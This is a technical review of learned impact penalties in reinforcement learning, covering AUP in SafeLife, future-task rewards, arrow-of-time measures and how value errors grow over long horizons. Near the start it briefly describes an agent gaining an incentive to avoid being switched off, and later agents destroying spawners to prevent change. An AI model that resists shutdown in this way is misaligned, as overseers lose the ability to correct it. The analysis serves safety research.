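Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own work. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by the role of the effect in the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so undoing it is fine, whereas saving the vase is the purpose of the task. They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. If the agent is rewarded on every step on which the vase is intact, it will lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

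Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, the states after the task is complete can have harmful side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those effects. Second, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, only rewards that accumulate along the way. Third, an agent that is rewarded for as long as the vase stands has a new reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection seems the most serious, because the off-switch was the original reason for using rollouts. They suggest using a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent from interfering with whatever the goal causes, while allowing it to undo everything else. That requires causal knowledge that no value function contains, and they leave open how to extend the approach to tasks without a goal state.

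The inaction baseline also brings back the need for a simulation. A stepwise rollout value depends only on the current state, so the agent can look it up. The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted depends on the starting state and the number of steps since. A geometric horizon model trained on inaction from the starting state wouldn't supply it, because the model discards the time step and the comparison needs both worlds at the same moment. The agent would have to keep a simulated world running alongside the real one. This takes little compute, only one simulated step for each real step, but the simulation is hard to keep accurate. After two years of daily steps it is 730 steps long, and no observation can correct it because nobody sees the world in which the agent did nothing.

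## How well have learned values worked as impact penalties?

An impact penalty based on exact values can still be wrong if those values describe the wrong future. In a large world, the agent must also approximate the values with a neural network, which is a further problem. Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of this approximation most directly in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They gave the same future-task reward to agents that stored their values in a table and to agents that used a goal-conditioned value network, then counted the side effects in small gridworlds.

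The agents with a table and the agents with a network both learned as they explored. Every agent with a table learned the best policy for its reward, so learning from experience did no harm in itself, and the differences come from the network and its settings.

### A table against a network

In the Vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, a box blocks the way, and the agent can either push it irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. The two Soko-coin worlds are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, one with two boxes and two coins and the other with three of each. The agent can collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, the experimenters counted how often the agent took the dish off the belt.

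| World | No impact measure | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

These are averages per episode at the end of training, for the version of the reward with a baseline. The network prevented most of the damage in every puzzle, but the share that remained grew with the puzzle's complexity, from 12% in Vase to 35% in Soko-coin-3.

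The average of 0.12 probably means that a few agents always broke the vase, rather than that every agent broke it now and then. Krakovna and colleagues trained 50 network agents per world and switched off random exploration for the last 1,000 episodes, so each agent should have behaved consistently. If 6 of 50 agents always broke the vase, the average would be 0.12 with a standard error of 0.05, which matches the reported margin. Eleven agents in 50 would give the 0.22 ± 0.06 reported for Box. So most networks were probably good enough to produce perfect behaviour, while a minority led to the side effect every time.

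Using a network instead of a table also weakened a bad incentive. Without a baseline, agents with a table took the sushi off the belt in every episode, but agents with a network did so in only 64% of episodes.

The network was tiny. Each of its halves had one hidden layer of 30 units and summarised a state in five numbers, so its error rate says little about what a large modern network could do. The two groups of agents also differed in other ways:

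- The discount factor was 0.99 for the tables and 0.95 for the networks, which gives effective horizons of 100 and 20 steps.
- In Soko-coin-2 the tables had a million episodes of training and the networks 100,000. (In Vase, Box and Sushi both had 50,000.)
- The experimenters set the weight of the future-task reward as high as they could without spoiling the task. For tables this meant that the agent still earned the full task reward, but for networks 90% was enough.

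The looser criterion should have helped the networks, since it allows a stronger incentive to avoid side effects, but the shorter training probably hurt them. It's hard to say whether the discount factor helped or hurt. The published results cover only behaviour, so they don't separate errors in the values from errors in the policy. Comparing the network's estimates with the table's, state by state, would have done so, and would have been easy in worlds this small.

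Learned values stored in tables also have limits, even in small gridworlds. In the 2019 gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor for their AUP agent without rollouts. On the level with the crate, the best setting was about 0.996. When the discount factor was closer to 1, the auxiliary Q-values took more experience to learn and results got worse. When it was much lower, the agent tended not to move at all, because the auxiliary Q-values then depended mostly on its immediate surroundings.

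### AUP in the Game of Life

The largest test of a learned impact penalty uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and a small disturbance can destroy a pattern or make it spread.

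In SafeLife, an agent moves through a grid, adding and removing cells. It earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which earn the agent no reward and are easy to destroy while it does its task.

Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by letting the board run for another 1,000 steps without the agent after the episode ends. They do the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted, and calculate how often each square is green in each run. The side-effect score is the amount of green that would have to move to make one run's pattern match the other's, multiplied by a measure of how far it would have to move. They recommend using the score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to avoid only the kind of damage it measures. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues adopt the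 score, but they describe it as a comparison of the boards at the end of the episode and don't mention the extra 1,000 steps.

Their version of AUP had to do without any such simulation. Training took five million steps and had three phases:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The experimenters used images of the board from this phase to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder tries to restore it. The encoder had to reduce each image to a single number, and this number became the auxiliary reward.
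2. For the next million steps, the agent learned to collect that reward, and a Q-network learned how much it could expect. The experimenters then froze this network.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its actual task, and the frozen network supplied the values for the one-step AUP penalty. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), either without a penalty or with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the episode. AUP's learned penalty added only 2 GPU-hours per run to the 6 that plain PPO took.

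| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Agent with the state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
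| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and lowered reward on only one. But the state-change penalty, which uses no value function, protected the green cells better than AUP did on two of the three static boards. Nothing on a static board moves by itself, so every damaged green cell also differs from its starting state, and the state-change penalty comes close to the hidden score.

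The simple penalty fails on the fourth task, where devices called spawners keep producing new cells at random. It penalizes the agent for all this growth, although the agent didn't cause it. Wainwright and Eckersley found that an agent with such a penalty would rather destroy the spawners than let the board change. This is a familiar problem with the starting-state baseline, and the learned value has a clear advantage here.

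AUP also distinguishes between changes that the agent can undo and those it can't. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

These experiments used $\gamma = 0.97$, which makes this limit 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step, 4.7 for one that takes five steps, and 33 for one it can never undo. An agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back later with only a small penalty, whereas the state-change penalty applies for as long as the crate is out of place.

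The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Each task used four randomly generated sets of eight levels, with up to five training runs per set, and the experimenters tested the agents on their training levels. AUP's results varied a good deal between sets. In a separate sweep over settings, the default version of AUP played the first task in the table again, on different random levels. It earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. One NeurIPS reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper considered the study a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation, and another pointed out that several of the main results overlap considerably.

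### More rewards, worse results

The sweep also produced some results that the authors did not expect. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife a single auxiliary reward worked well, and four or eight worked worse. Larger encodings, in which the encoder compressed the board to 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, mostly led to more side effects as well. Even so, AUP's worst combination of encoding size and number of training levels caused fewer side effects than PPO did on the same number of levels. (More training levels also made things worse, which is a separate question of how well values carry over to new situations.)

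Turner and colleagues suspect that the Q-networks for the larger encodings were inaccurate. Their learning curves show that auxiliary rewards based on more numbers are harder to learn, so the frozen network was probably less accurate after a million steps. A reviewer objected that the experiment can't show whether a richer description of the board is better or worse in itself, because the richer description also comes with a worse estimate.

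The part of the sweep that varied the number of auxiliary rewards kept the encoding at a single number. According to the paper, the auxiliary reward is then just the encoder's output, perhaps multiplied by a random constant. Four or eight auxiliary rewards were therefore four or eight copies of one reward, each with its own Q-network. With exact values, eight copies would give the same penalty as one, apart from its scale. The worse results must come from the change in scale, from errors in the Q-networks or from chance. The experiment didn't test a more varied set of goals, so it doesn't show that such a set would make a worse impact measure.

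Errors in the Q-networks shrink the difference in penalty between actions that affect the auxiliary value and actions that don't. Suppose the estimated difference between acting and doing nothing contains a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. An action with no effect on the auxiliary value should receive no penalty, but because the formula takes the absolute value, errors in either direction count as impact, and the average penalty is about $0.8\sigma$. An action whose true effect is $\sigma$ receives an average penalty of about $1.17\sigma$, so the gap between the two shrinks from $\sigma$ to about $0.37\sigma$. Extra Q-networks make the penalty less erratic but don't restore the gap, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging.

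The no-op's penalty is exactly zero, however inaccurate the network is, because the formula subtracts the no-op's value from itself. Estimation errors therefore make every other action look worse than doing nothing. In the sweep, raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 the agent stopped moving. A strong enough penalty would stop the agent even with exact values, but estimation errors should make this happen at a lower $\lambda$.

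### Why would one random reward be enough?

A single number from an autoencoder isn't an obvious stand-in for everything people might care about. Turner and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why it might work. The first, which they had drawn from the gridworlds, is that attainable values rise and fall together across rewards, so the value of almost any one goal would reveal the loss of a pattern.

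If that were the whole explanation, any random reward should work. One test used a reward that shrinks the image of the board and adds up its pixels with random weights. It cut side effects by 48% on the task with random growth, but made only a small difference on the other three tasks. The gridworld with the crate had needed about five random rewards, even though it was far smaller. So perhaps optimal values are correlated in the way the hypothesis requires, but are hard to learn. The autoencoder gives a smoother reward, whose values a Q-network can learn in a million steps.

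The method may have worked for a reason specific to this game. Nobody seems to have checked what the encoder's number represents. If it roughly tracks how much life there is on the board, the auxiliary value would respond to destroyed patterns, but one couldn't expect the same method to work in an office or a power grid. Turner and colleagues say that better ways of interpreting the Q-networks would make the results easier to understand.

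The second hypothesis is that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides a learner towards its task. AUP started on its task only after 1.1 million steps, but then learned faster than PPO, and on two tasks it reached PPO's final reward at about the same time. This suggests that the penalty did more than hinder learning. Shaping could also explain some of the reduction in side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley observed that, even without a penalty, side effects fall by 30–50% early in training as agents stop wandering and concentrate on their goals.

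Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, though, because AUP still did less damage than PPO on the boards with more green cells, where AUP's episodes were much longer (about 780 steps against 472). A control would help, such as a penalty of the same size that is unrelated to the future, but the published experiments don't include one.

These experiments also didn't measure whether the frozen Q-network's values were right. The agent needs only a rough ranking of its next few actions, which a badly calibrated network can supply. The damage also happens quickly. On a static board, a disturbed pattern usually collapses or settles within a few steps, well inside the effective horizon of about 33 steps at $\gamma = 0.97$. Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen that discount factor because their agents learned the task best with it. In SafeLife, an agent loses its reward for a finished pattern if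 the pattern later falls apart. With a longer horizon, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel, which makes exploration difficult, and with a shorter one the agent gets stuck guarding what it has built.

Some SafeLife levels test foresight by making the agent cross the board through one of two regions. One region holds green oscillating patterns that never recover from a disturbance, and the other holds yellow patterns that look just as disturbed at first but soon grow back. An agent with a good estimate of long-run value should cross the yellow region, while an agent with a short-sighted estimate has no reason to prefer it. Turner and colleagues left these levels to future work.

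An agent's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent. This seems a serious gap in a safety measure, since a robot penalized only for damage in its own surroundings could cause damage elsewhere without penalty.

### Learning which way time runs

A different approach is to learn irreversibility directly, without auxiliary goals. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network $h$ that gives every state a number, so that the number tends to go up as time passes. Broken vases accumulate and rarely mend themselves, so states with more of them get higher numbers. The network learns from an agent that acts at random, by maximising

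$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term rewards any increase from one step to the next. The second, weighted by $\mu$, keeps the numbers from growing without limit.

It helps to work this out for a world with only two states, $A$ and $B$. If the random agent goes from $A$ to $B$ with frequency $p$ and back with frequency $q$, the best choice is

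$$h(B) - h(A) = \frac{1}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

The difference is zero if traffic is equal in both directions, and reaches its maximum, $1/(2\mu)$, if no traffic ever returns from $B$. The impact penalty for a step is then a constant times the increase in $h$, or zero if $h$ falls.

This measure is related to reachability but isn't a value function, because it involves no discount factor, bootstrapping or best policy. In a seven-by-seven world with vases, Rahaman and colleagues found that $h$ stays flat while the agent walks around, but $h$ jumps by about the same amount each time the agent breaks a vase. The tenth vase therefore counts about as much as the first, which isn't the case under unweighted relative reachability. In Sokoban, $h$ rises sharply when the agent pushes a box against a wall.

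They also compared the method with a known answer, which the studies of AUP and future tasks don't do for their networks. They used a particle that moves at random in a bowl-shaped potential, where a physical quantity called free energy can only decrease with time. After rescaling, the learned measure followed the free energy closely, though not perfectly.

The weaknesses come from the random agent. It seldom gets far in a complicated world, so the network learns little about states that only a competent agent can reach. It is also clumsy, so the learned measure doesn't distinguish between what is impossible to undo and what merely takes skill to undo. In one experiment with a car on a hilly track with friction, the learned measure $h$ reflected the height of the hills, with its highest values at the bottom of the valley. A penalty based on $h$ would penalize a car for rolling downhill even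 if the driver knew how to get back up. A more skilful agent causes the opposite problem. Rahaman and colleagues note that data from someone who repairs broken pottery could teach the network that vases tend to become whole.

The network can also learn the wrong signal. When the state included a clock, $h$ tracked the clock and rose at every step, though the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Similarly, the measure has no baseline to separate the agent's effects from everything else that wears out or runs down, so an agent penalized whenever $h$ rises would have a reason to stop the sushi belt.

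### Tests since 2020

Six years on, there seems to be no independent replication of the SafeLife results, and no test of AUP with learned values in a clearly harder world. In 2021, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used SafeLife again in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, but studied only agents without an impact penalty. They trained PPO and another common algorithm for 5, 10 and 30 million steps on one of the building tasks, at 13 levels of difficulty. As the other measures of performance improved, side effects rose or fell depending on how capable the agent was for the size and complexity of the board. This makes the earlier percentages harder to interpret, because they are relative to the damage done by plain PPO, which isn't fixed.

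A recent method based on AUP avoids learned values. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list AUP's need for auxiliary Q-functions as a limitation and replace these functions with arbitrary scores, for example from smaller language models.

Most of the related work since then concerns a narrower problem, namely how a robot can learn without a person putting it back to the start after every mistake. Here, too, the agent benefits from knowing which steps it can't take back. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) proposes a learned estimate $\hat\rho(s')$, between 0 and 1, of whether the agent can recover from the next state $s'$. It then changes the target for the task's own Q-value to

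$$\hat\rho(s')\left[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\right] + \left(1-\hat\rho(s')\right)\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last fraction is slightly lower than the worst total reward possible, so the agent treats an irrecoverable state as worse than any other. This protects the agent's future performance on its task. It wouldn't protect a vase that the task doesn't need, unless the definition of recovery included the vase. Someone also has to supply the estimator with labels for which states are recoverable.

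*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a learned estimate of reversibility with a rollback operator that undoes bad steps. In two test environments, this reduced catastrophic failures by over 99% compared with plain Q-learning and raised total reward by 55–66%. Experiments that removed parts of the method showed that rollback mattered most. One component, a learned estimate of which states come before others, resembles the arrow of time, and it made results worse when used without rollback. An impact penalty has no rollback, since it is meant to prevent steps that can't be undone. The method also hadn't yet been extended from tables to deep networks.

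*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varied how hard it is to escape from a trap and compared many of these methods, including *Learning to Undo* and the older Leave No Trace. Leave No Trace trains a second policy to return to the start and, as Rahaman and colleagues explain, uses that policy's value function to detect irreversible steps, so it too uses a learned value instead of looking ahead. All the methods worked when escape was easy. As escape became impossible, they all ended up in the trap, while ordinary agents that had someone to reset them kept learning. *REVERSAL-BENCH* attributes this to recovery policies that can't find a way out once the trap's pull exceeds the strength of the motors. An impact penalty needs the estimate to be right one step earlier, while the agent is still outside the trap.

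## How do errors grow as the horizon lengthens?

The learned penalties that researchers have tested have short horizons. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in SafeLife, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps, and 0.996 in the earlier gridworlds, which gives 250. If each step were a day, the longer horizon would cover about eight months. An effect ten years away would have a weight of $0.996^{3650}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so almost anything that happens that late would have a negligible effect on the penalty.

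A short horizon also makes permanent damage harder to distinguish from a temporary setback. The AUP penalty for a change that takes $k$ steps to undo is at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. The agent could spend those $k$ steps undoing the change, earn nothing on the way, and then collect whatever it could have had before, so it loses at most a share $1-\gamma^k$ of the earlier value. The table shows the bound as a share of the largest possible penalty, which applies to a change that nobody can undo.

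| Steps needed to undo the change | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 | γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95% | 33% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 26% |

At γ = 0.97, a change that takes 100 steps to undo can score 95% of the maximum, almost the same as a permanent one. These scores are upper limits, reached only if the auxiliary reward is at its maximum in the old state and zero on the way back. Treating a long setback as permanent can make the agent less cautious, because it leaves almost no reason to choose the setback when the alternative is a permanent loss.

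### Why not raise the discount factor?

A higher γ lets more of the errors in learned values accumulate. If the values were exact, a higher γ would solve both problems.

Suppose that a learned value misses its own one-step target by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and let $E$ be the largest error in the value itself. The target consists of a reward, which is correct, and a discounted estimate of the next value, which is off by at most $\gamma E$. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't change this, since the largest of several numbers that are each off by at most $E$ is also off by at most $E$. So $E \le \varepsilon + \gamma E$, which gives

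$$E \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A one-step error of 0.01 can grow to 0.33 at γ = 0.97, 2.5 at γ = 0.996 and 33 at γ = 0.9997.

The worst case occurs in an ordinary situation, where a state gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and the agent's initial estimate of its value is 0. The true value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and after $n$ updates the estimate is $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. The next correction is only $\gamma^n$, but the estimate is still too low by $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, after 750 updates, the corrections have shrunk to about 0.05 and learning looks nearly finished, but the estimate is still about 12 below the true value of 250.

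In this example, the agent needs about $3/(1-\gamma)$ updates to get within 5% of the true value, which is 100 updates at γ = 0.97, 750 at γ = 0.996 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9997. This is probably why AUP did worse on the Options level when Turner and colleagues raised γ above about 0.996. Those agents stored their values in tables, so a longer horizon slows learning even without a neural network.

With a network, more updates don't eliminate the errors. The network also has to fit a wider range of values as γ rises, and its errors probably grow with that range. If every fit is off by 0.1% of the largest possible value, the error in the final estimate can reach 3% of that value at γ = 0.97, 25% at γ = 0.996, and more than 300% at γ = 0.9997.

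### Do the errors cancel?

The bound assumes that all errors point the same way. For a fixed policy in a world without chance, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, write the error exactly. If $e_t$ is the one-step error at step $t$, the error in the value is

$$e_t + \gamma e_{t+1} + \gamma^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the one-step errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the value is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the typical one-step error. This factor is 4 at γ = 0.97, 11 at γ = 0.996 and 41 at γ = 0.9997, compared with 33, 250 and 3,333 in the worst case.

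There are good reasons to expect errors that don't cancel. Xu and colleagues mention shrinkage, where a network's estimates are slightly too close to zero. Suppose every step towards a goal costs 1, there is no discounting, and each fitted value is 1% closer to zero than its target. The estimated cost of a state is then 0.99 times the sum of 1 and the next state's estimated cost. This estimate can never exceed 99, however far away the goal is, so it is about the same for a state 4,000 steps from the goal as for one 500 steps away. Q-learning also has a bias in the other direction, because its target uses the highest of several estimates, which tends to be an overestimate.

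An impact penalty subtracts one value estimate from another, so errors shared by both cancel. If the action and the no-op soon lead to the same state, both estimates contain the same later errors. But if the action causes a permanent change, the two futures stay different and their errors do not cancel. The estimated difference should therefore be less reliable for the actions a penalty is meant to prevent than for harmless ones, although the true difference is also larger for those actions.

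### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether errors accumulate in practice, using a task where they could compare the learned values with the true ones. The task, called a combination lock, is a chain of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting, so under the best policy the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so gaps in the data can't explain the results.

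They trained two versions of Q-learning with neural networks, one that bootstrapped after every step and one that added up the rewards of 64 steps before using an estimate, which reduces a chain of 4,096 links to 64. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones. Their errors grew with distance from the end of the chain, as expected from the sum above, and the one-step agent's success rate fell faster as the chain got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

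A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate long-run estimate. Xu and colleagues give a rule of thumb for undiscounted tasks with random errors: over a horizon of $H$ steps, the typical error at the start is $\sqrt{H \times \text{loss}}$. A loss of 0.01 means a typical one-step error of 0.1. Over 4,096 steps, that same loss can produce an error of about 6 if the one-step errors are random, or about 410 if they all have the same sign.

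Xu and colleagues' version of the experiment fits the rule badly. When they lengthened the chain from 512 to 4,096 states, the total error from one-step learning grew by a factor of about 1,000. If the error added at each step had stayed the same size, the total would have grown by a factor of less than 3 for random errors, or 8 for errors in one direction. So the error added at each step must have grown too, perhaps because training was unfinished. In a standard set-up, the targets come from a slowly changing copy of the network that lags about 200 updates behind. Information about the goal would then need around 800,000 updates to cross 4,096 states, and Xu and colleagues trained for a million. But Park and colleagues trained for five million and still found large errors.

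### A billion steps of data

More data doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Park and colleagues generated logs of up to one billion steps, a thousand times the usual size, for four simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In one task a robot arm rearranges eight cubes, in two it solves large button puzzles, and in the fourth a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agents learned only from these logs.

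None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and their success rates often levelled off well below 100%. All four failed completely with the eight cubes. They generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, using data from the same kind of script, so the data should have been sufficient for the harder tasks too. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't fully solve them. Using targets that span 25 or 50 steps, without changing the network, often helped much more.

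These results are weaker evidence about value functions than the combination lock results, because they measure only how often the robot succeeds. One of the failing methods imitates the logged actions and learns no values. With the eight cubes, agents made progress only if they also split the policy into subgoals, which suggests that long tasks make policies as well as values hard to learn.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, examined the value estimates in the giant maze. The reward there is −1 or 0 on every step, so no true value can be positive. In 14 of 15 training runs with one-step learning, the average estimate rose above zero and eventually exceeded 900. A designer who knows the range of the rewards can easily detect this kind of failure, because the estimates fall outside the range of possible values. The same check would miss shrinkage, because shrunken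 estimates stay within that range.

### Errors in a long rollout

A rollout with a perfect model has none of these errors, but a learned model's errors compound because each simulated step starts from a state that the model itself produced. How fast the error grows depends on the world. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error in the simulated state by a factor $c$ and adds a small new error $\varepsilon$. If disturbances die out, with $c = 0.9$, the total never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. After a thousand steps, the total is $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ if $c = 1$ and about two million $\varepsilon$ if $c = 1.01$.

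An error in the simulated state matters only if it changes the rewards, so it's more useful to ask how wrong the value can be. Say the model gets the next state wrong with probability $p$. A single wrong turn can cost up to the whole remaining value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and there are roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on which it could happen. The value can therefore be off by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

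With $p = 0.001$, this is 3% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.97, 25% at γ = 0.996, and again more than 300% at γ = 0.9997. These percentages are nearly the same as for a network whose fits are off by 0.1% of the range, so in the worst case, simulating every step with a learned model is no more accurate than bootstrapping.

Chance adds noise even when the model is perfect. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total from one rollout at γ = 0.996 has a standard deviation of about 5.6, and reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 takes about 3,100 rollouts. Each rollout needs about 750 steps to cover 95% of the discounted weight, so evaluating one action under one auxiliary reward takes over two million simulated steps. The number can be far higher if an early chance event determines everything that follows, as in the chain of forks in *The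 Variance of Thought*. If the simulator allows it, replaying the same random events after the action and after the no-op would remove the noise that the two futures share.

Simulating $n$ steps and adding a learned value at the end multiplies the error in that value by $\gamma^n$. With a long horizon, $\gamma$ is close to 1, so the error shrinks slowly. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the nine-step rollout used in the AUP gridworlds leaves 96% of the error, and halving it takes 173 steps. Nine steps were enough to reveal a shutdown two steps away, but they wouldn't correct a poor long-run estimate.

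The same few steps help much more if they are part of every training target. By the same argument as before, $E \le \varepsilon + \gamma^n E$, so

$$E \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

With $n = 20$ and γ = 0.996, the worst-case factor falls from 250 to 13, as long as the 20 steps in the target are correct.

### Longer targets from logged data

The simplest way to get such targets is to read the $n$ steps from a log, which requires no model. The log contains what some agent actually did, however, and not what the best policy would have done. If a good action came before a series of poor ones, the target blames the good action for them. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in a rough formula for the squared error at the start of an undiscounted task:

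$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n} \times \text{loss} \;+\; \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is how much worse the average logged action is than the policy whose value one wants.

Over 1,000 steps with a loss of 0.01, one-step learning gives an error of about 3.2. Ten-step targets reduce the error to 1.3 if logged actions are worse by 0.001 on average, but raise it to 9 if they are worse by 0.01. Whether longer targets help therefore depends on how good the logged actions are, and no single $n$ suits every part of the log.

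This is likely to be a serious problem for auxiliary values. An agent in training pursues its own task or explores at random, and hardly ever pursues the auxiliary reward. Most of its actions are therefore poor choices for earning that reward, and long targets would make the attainable value look too low. The value of doing nothing is an exception if the log contains long idle stretches, because the logged actions there match the policy being evaluated.

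In the giant maze, Abraham and colleagues found the trade-off that the formula predicts. One-step learning never reached the goal. Four-step targets reached it 38.4% of the time, and longer targets did worse, with a success rate of 6.1% at 64 steps. Their own method keeps the one-step target and uses the logged steps as a consistency check. The best policy can't do worse than following the logged actions for a while and then acting optimally, so the logged rewards plus a later estimate give a lower limit for the earlier value. The same inequality gives an upper limit for the later value. Training corrects estimates only when they violate a limit. With logged sequences of 64 steps, this method raised the success rate to 75.7% and kept the values in the possible range. When outcomes are random, the limits hold only on average, so a lucky run can still push a value too high.

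Xu and colleagues instead decide for each logged action whether to extend a target through it. They extend the target only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of a few alternatives sampled from a model of the logged behaviour. Across six OGBench task groups, this method succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the best version with a fixed number of steps. Most of its targets (77%) still covered only one step, and none covered more than six. The gain came from choosing which targets to extend. The method's weakness is that it compares actions using the same value estimates that the network is still learning.

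They also found that replacing just 0.2% of the actions in the combination lock logs with wrong ones made 64-step learning diverge, while their method stayed more accurate than either alternative at every length. Longer targets also contain more chance events, and *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) aims to suppress the targets that vary too much to be reliable.

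The longest tasks in these studies have many steps but cover little time. Xu and colleagues tested robot tasks of up to 5,000 steps, with γ = 0.9999 and 50 steps per second, so the longest run lasts 100 seconds. At one step a day, 5,000 steps would take almost 14 years. Since errors accumulate per step, a designer could cover more time by making each step longer. With monthly steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about eight years. But the stepwise baseline would then compare a month of activity with a month of doing nothing, which is a very coarse way to judge a single action.

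### Predicting a distant state directly

Horizon models avoid the long chain of simulated states by predicting a later state directly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) points out a weakness in geometric horizon models. At a high discount factor, they must also learn about rare and very distant states, which are the hardest to predict.

A universal horizon model takes the number of steps $n$ as an input and produces a sample of the state $n$ steps later under a given policy. It learns the one-step case from data. For longer horizons it bootstraps, training its prediction for $n+1$ steps after the present state to match its prediction for $n$ steps after the next state. To learn values, the agent draws a random horizon up to a maximum and uses a learned value beyond that. On 100 OGBench tasks, the method's average success rate was 14%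 higher than that of the strongest competing method.

The errors of step-by-step simulation still occur, but during training, because the prediction for 100 steps depends on the one for 99. Chung and colleagues found that long predictions were inaccurate early in training, so they lengthened the horizon gradually.

Such a model keeps track of time, so the designer of an impact measure could train one on inaction and use it in place of the long simulation that the inaction baseline needs. The paper that introduced the model doesn't discuss this use, and nobody seems to have tried it.

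### Joining short estimates

Reachability has a structure that allows a different shortcut. If getting from $s$ to $w$ takes 500 steps and getting from $w$ to $g$ takes another 500, then $g$ is at most 1,000 steps from $s$. In terms of values, and in a world without chance,

$$V^*(s,g) \;\ge\; V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g),$$

with equality if $w$ lies on a shortest route. In *Transitive RL* (2025), Park, Oberai and colleagues use this to learn values by divide and conquer. The target for a long stretch is the product of the values of two shorter ones. In the best case, a distance of 1,024 steps takes only ten rounds of doubling instead of 1,024 one-step updates.

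Fewer rounds don't always mean smaller errors. If each fit is off by a fixed number of steps in the same direction, the errors of both halves add up, and the total still grows in proportion to the distance. Divide and conquer does much better when errors are proportional to the estimate. With the 1% shrinkage from before, one-step learning can never estimate a distance above 99 steps, while ten doublings that each lose 1% estimate a distance of 1,024 steps as about 926.

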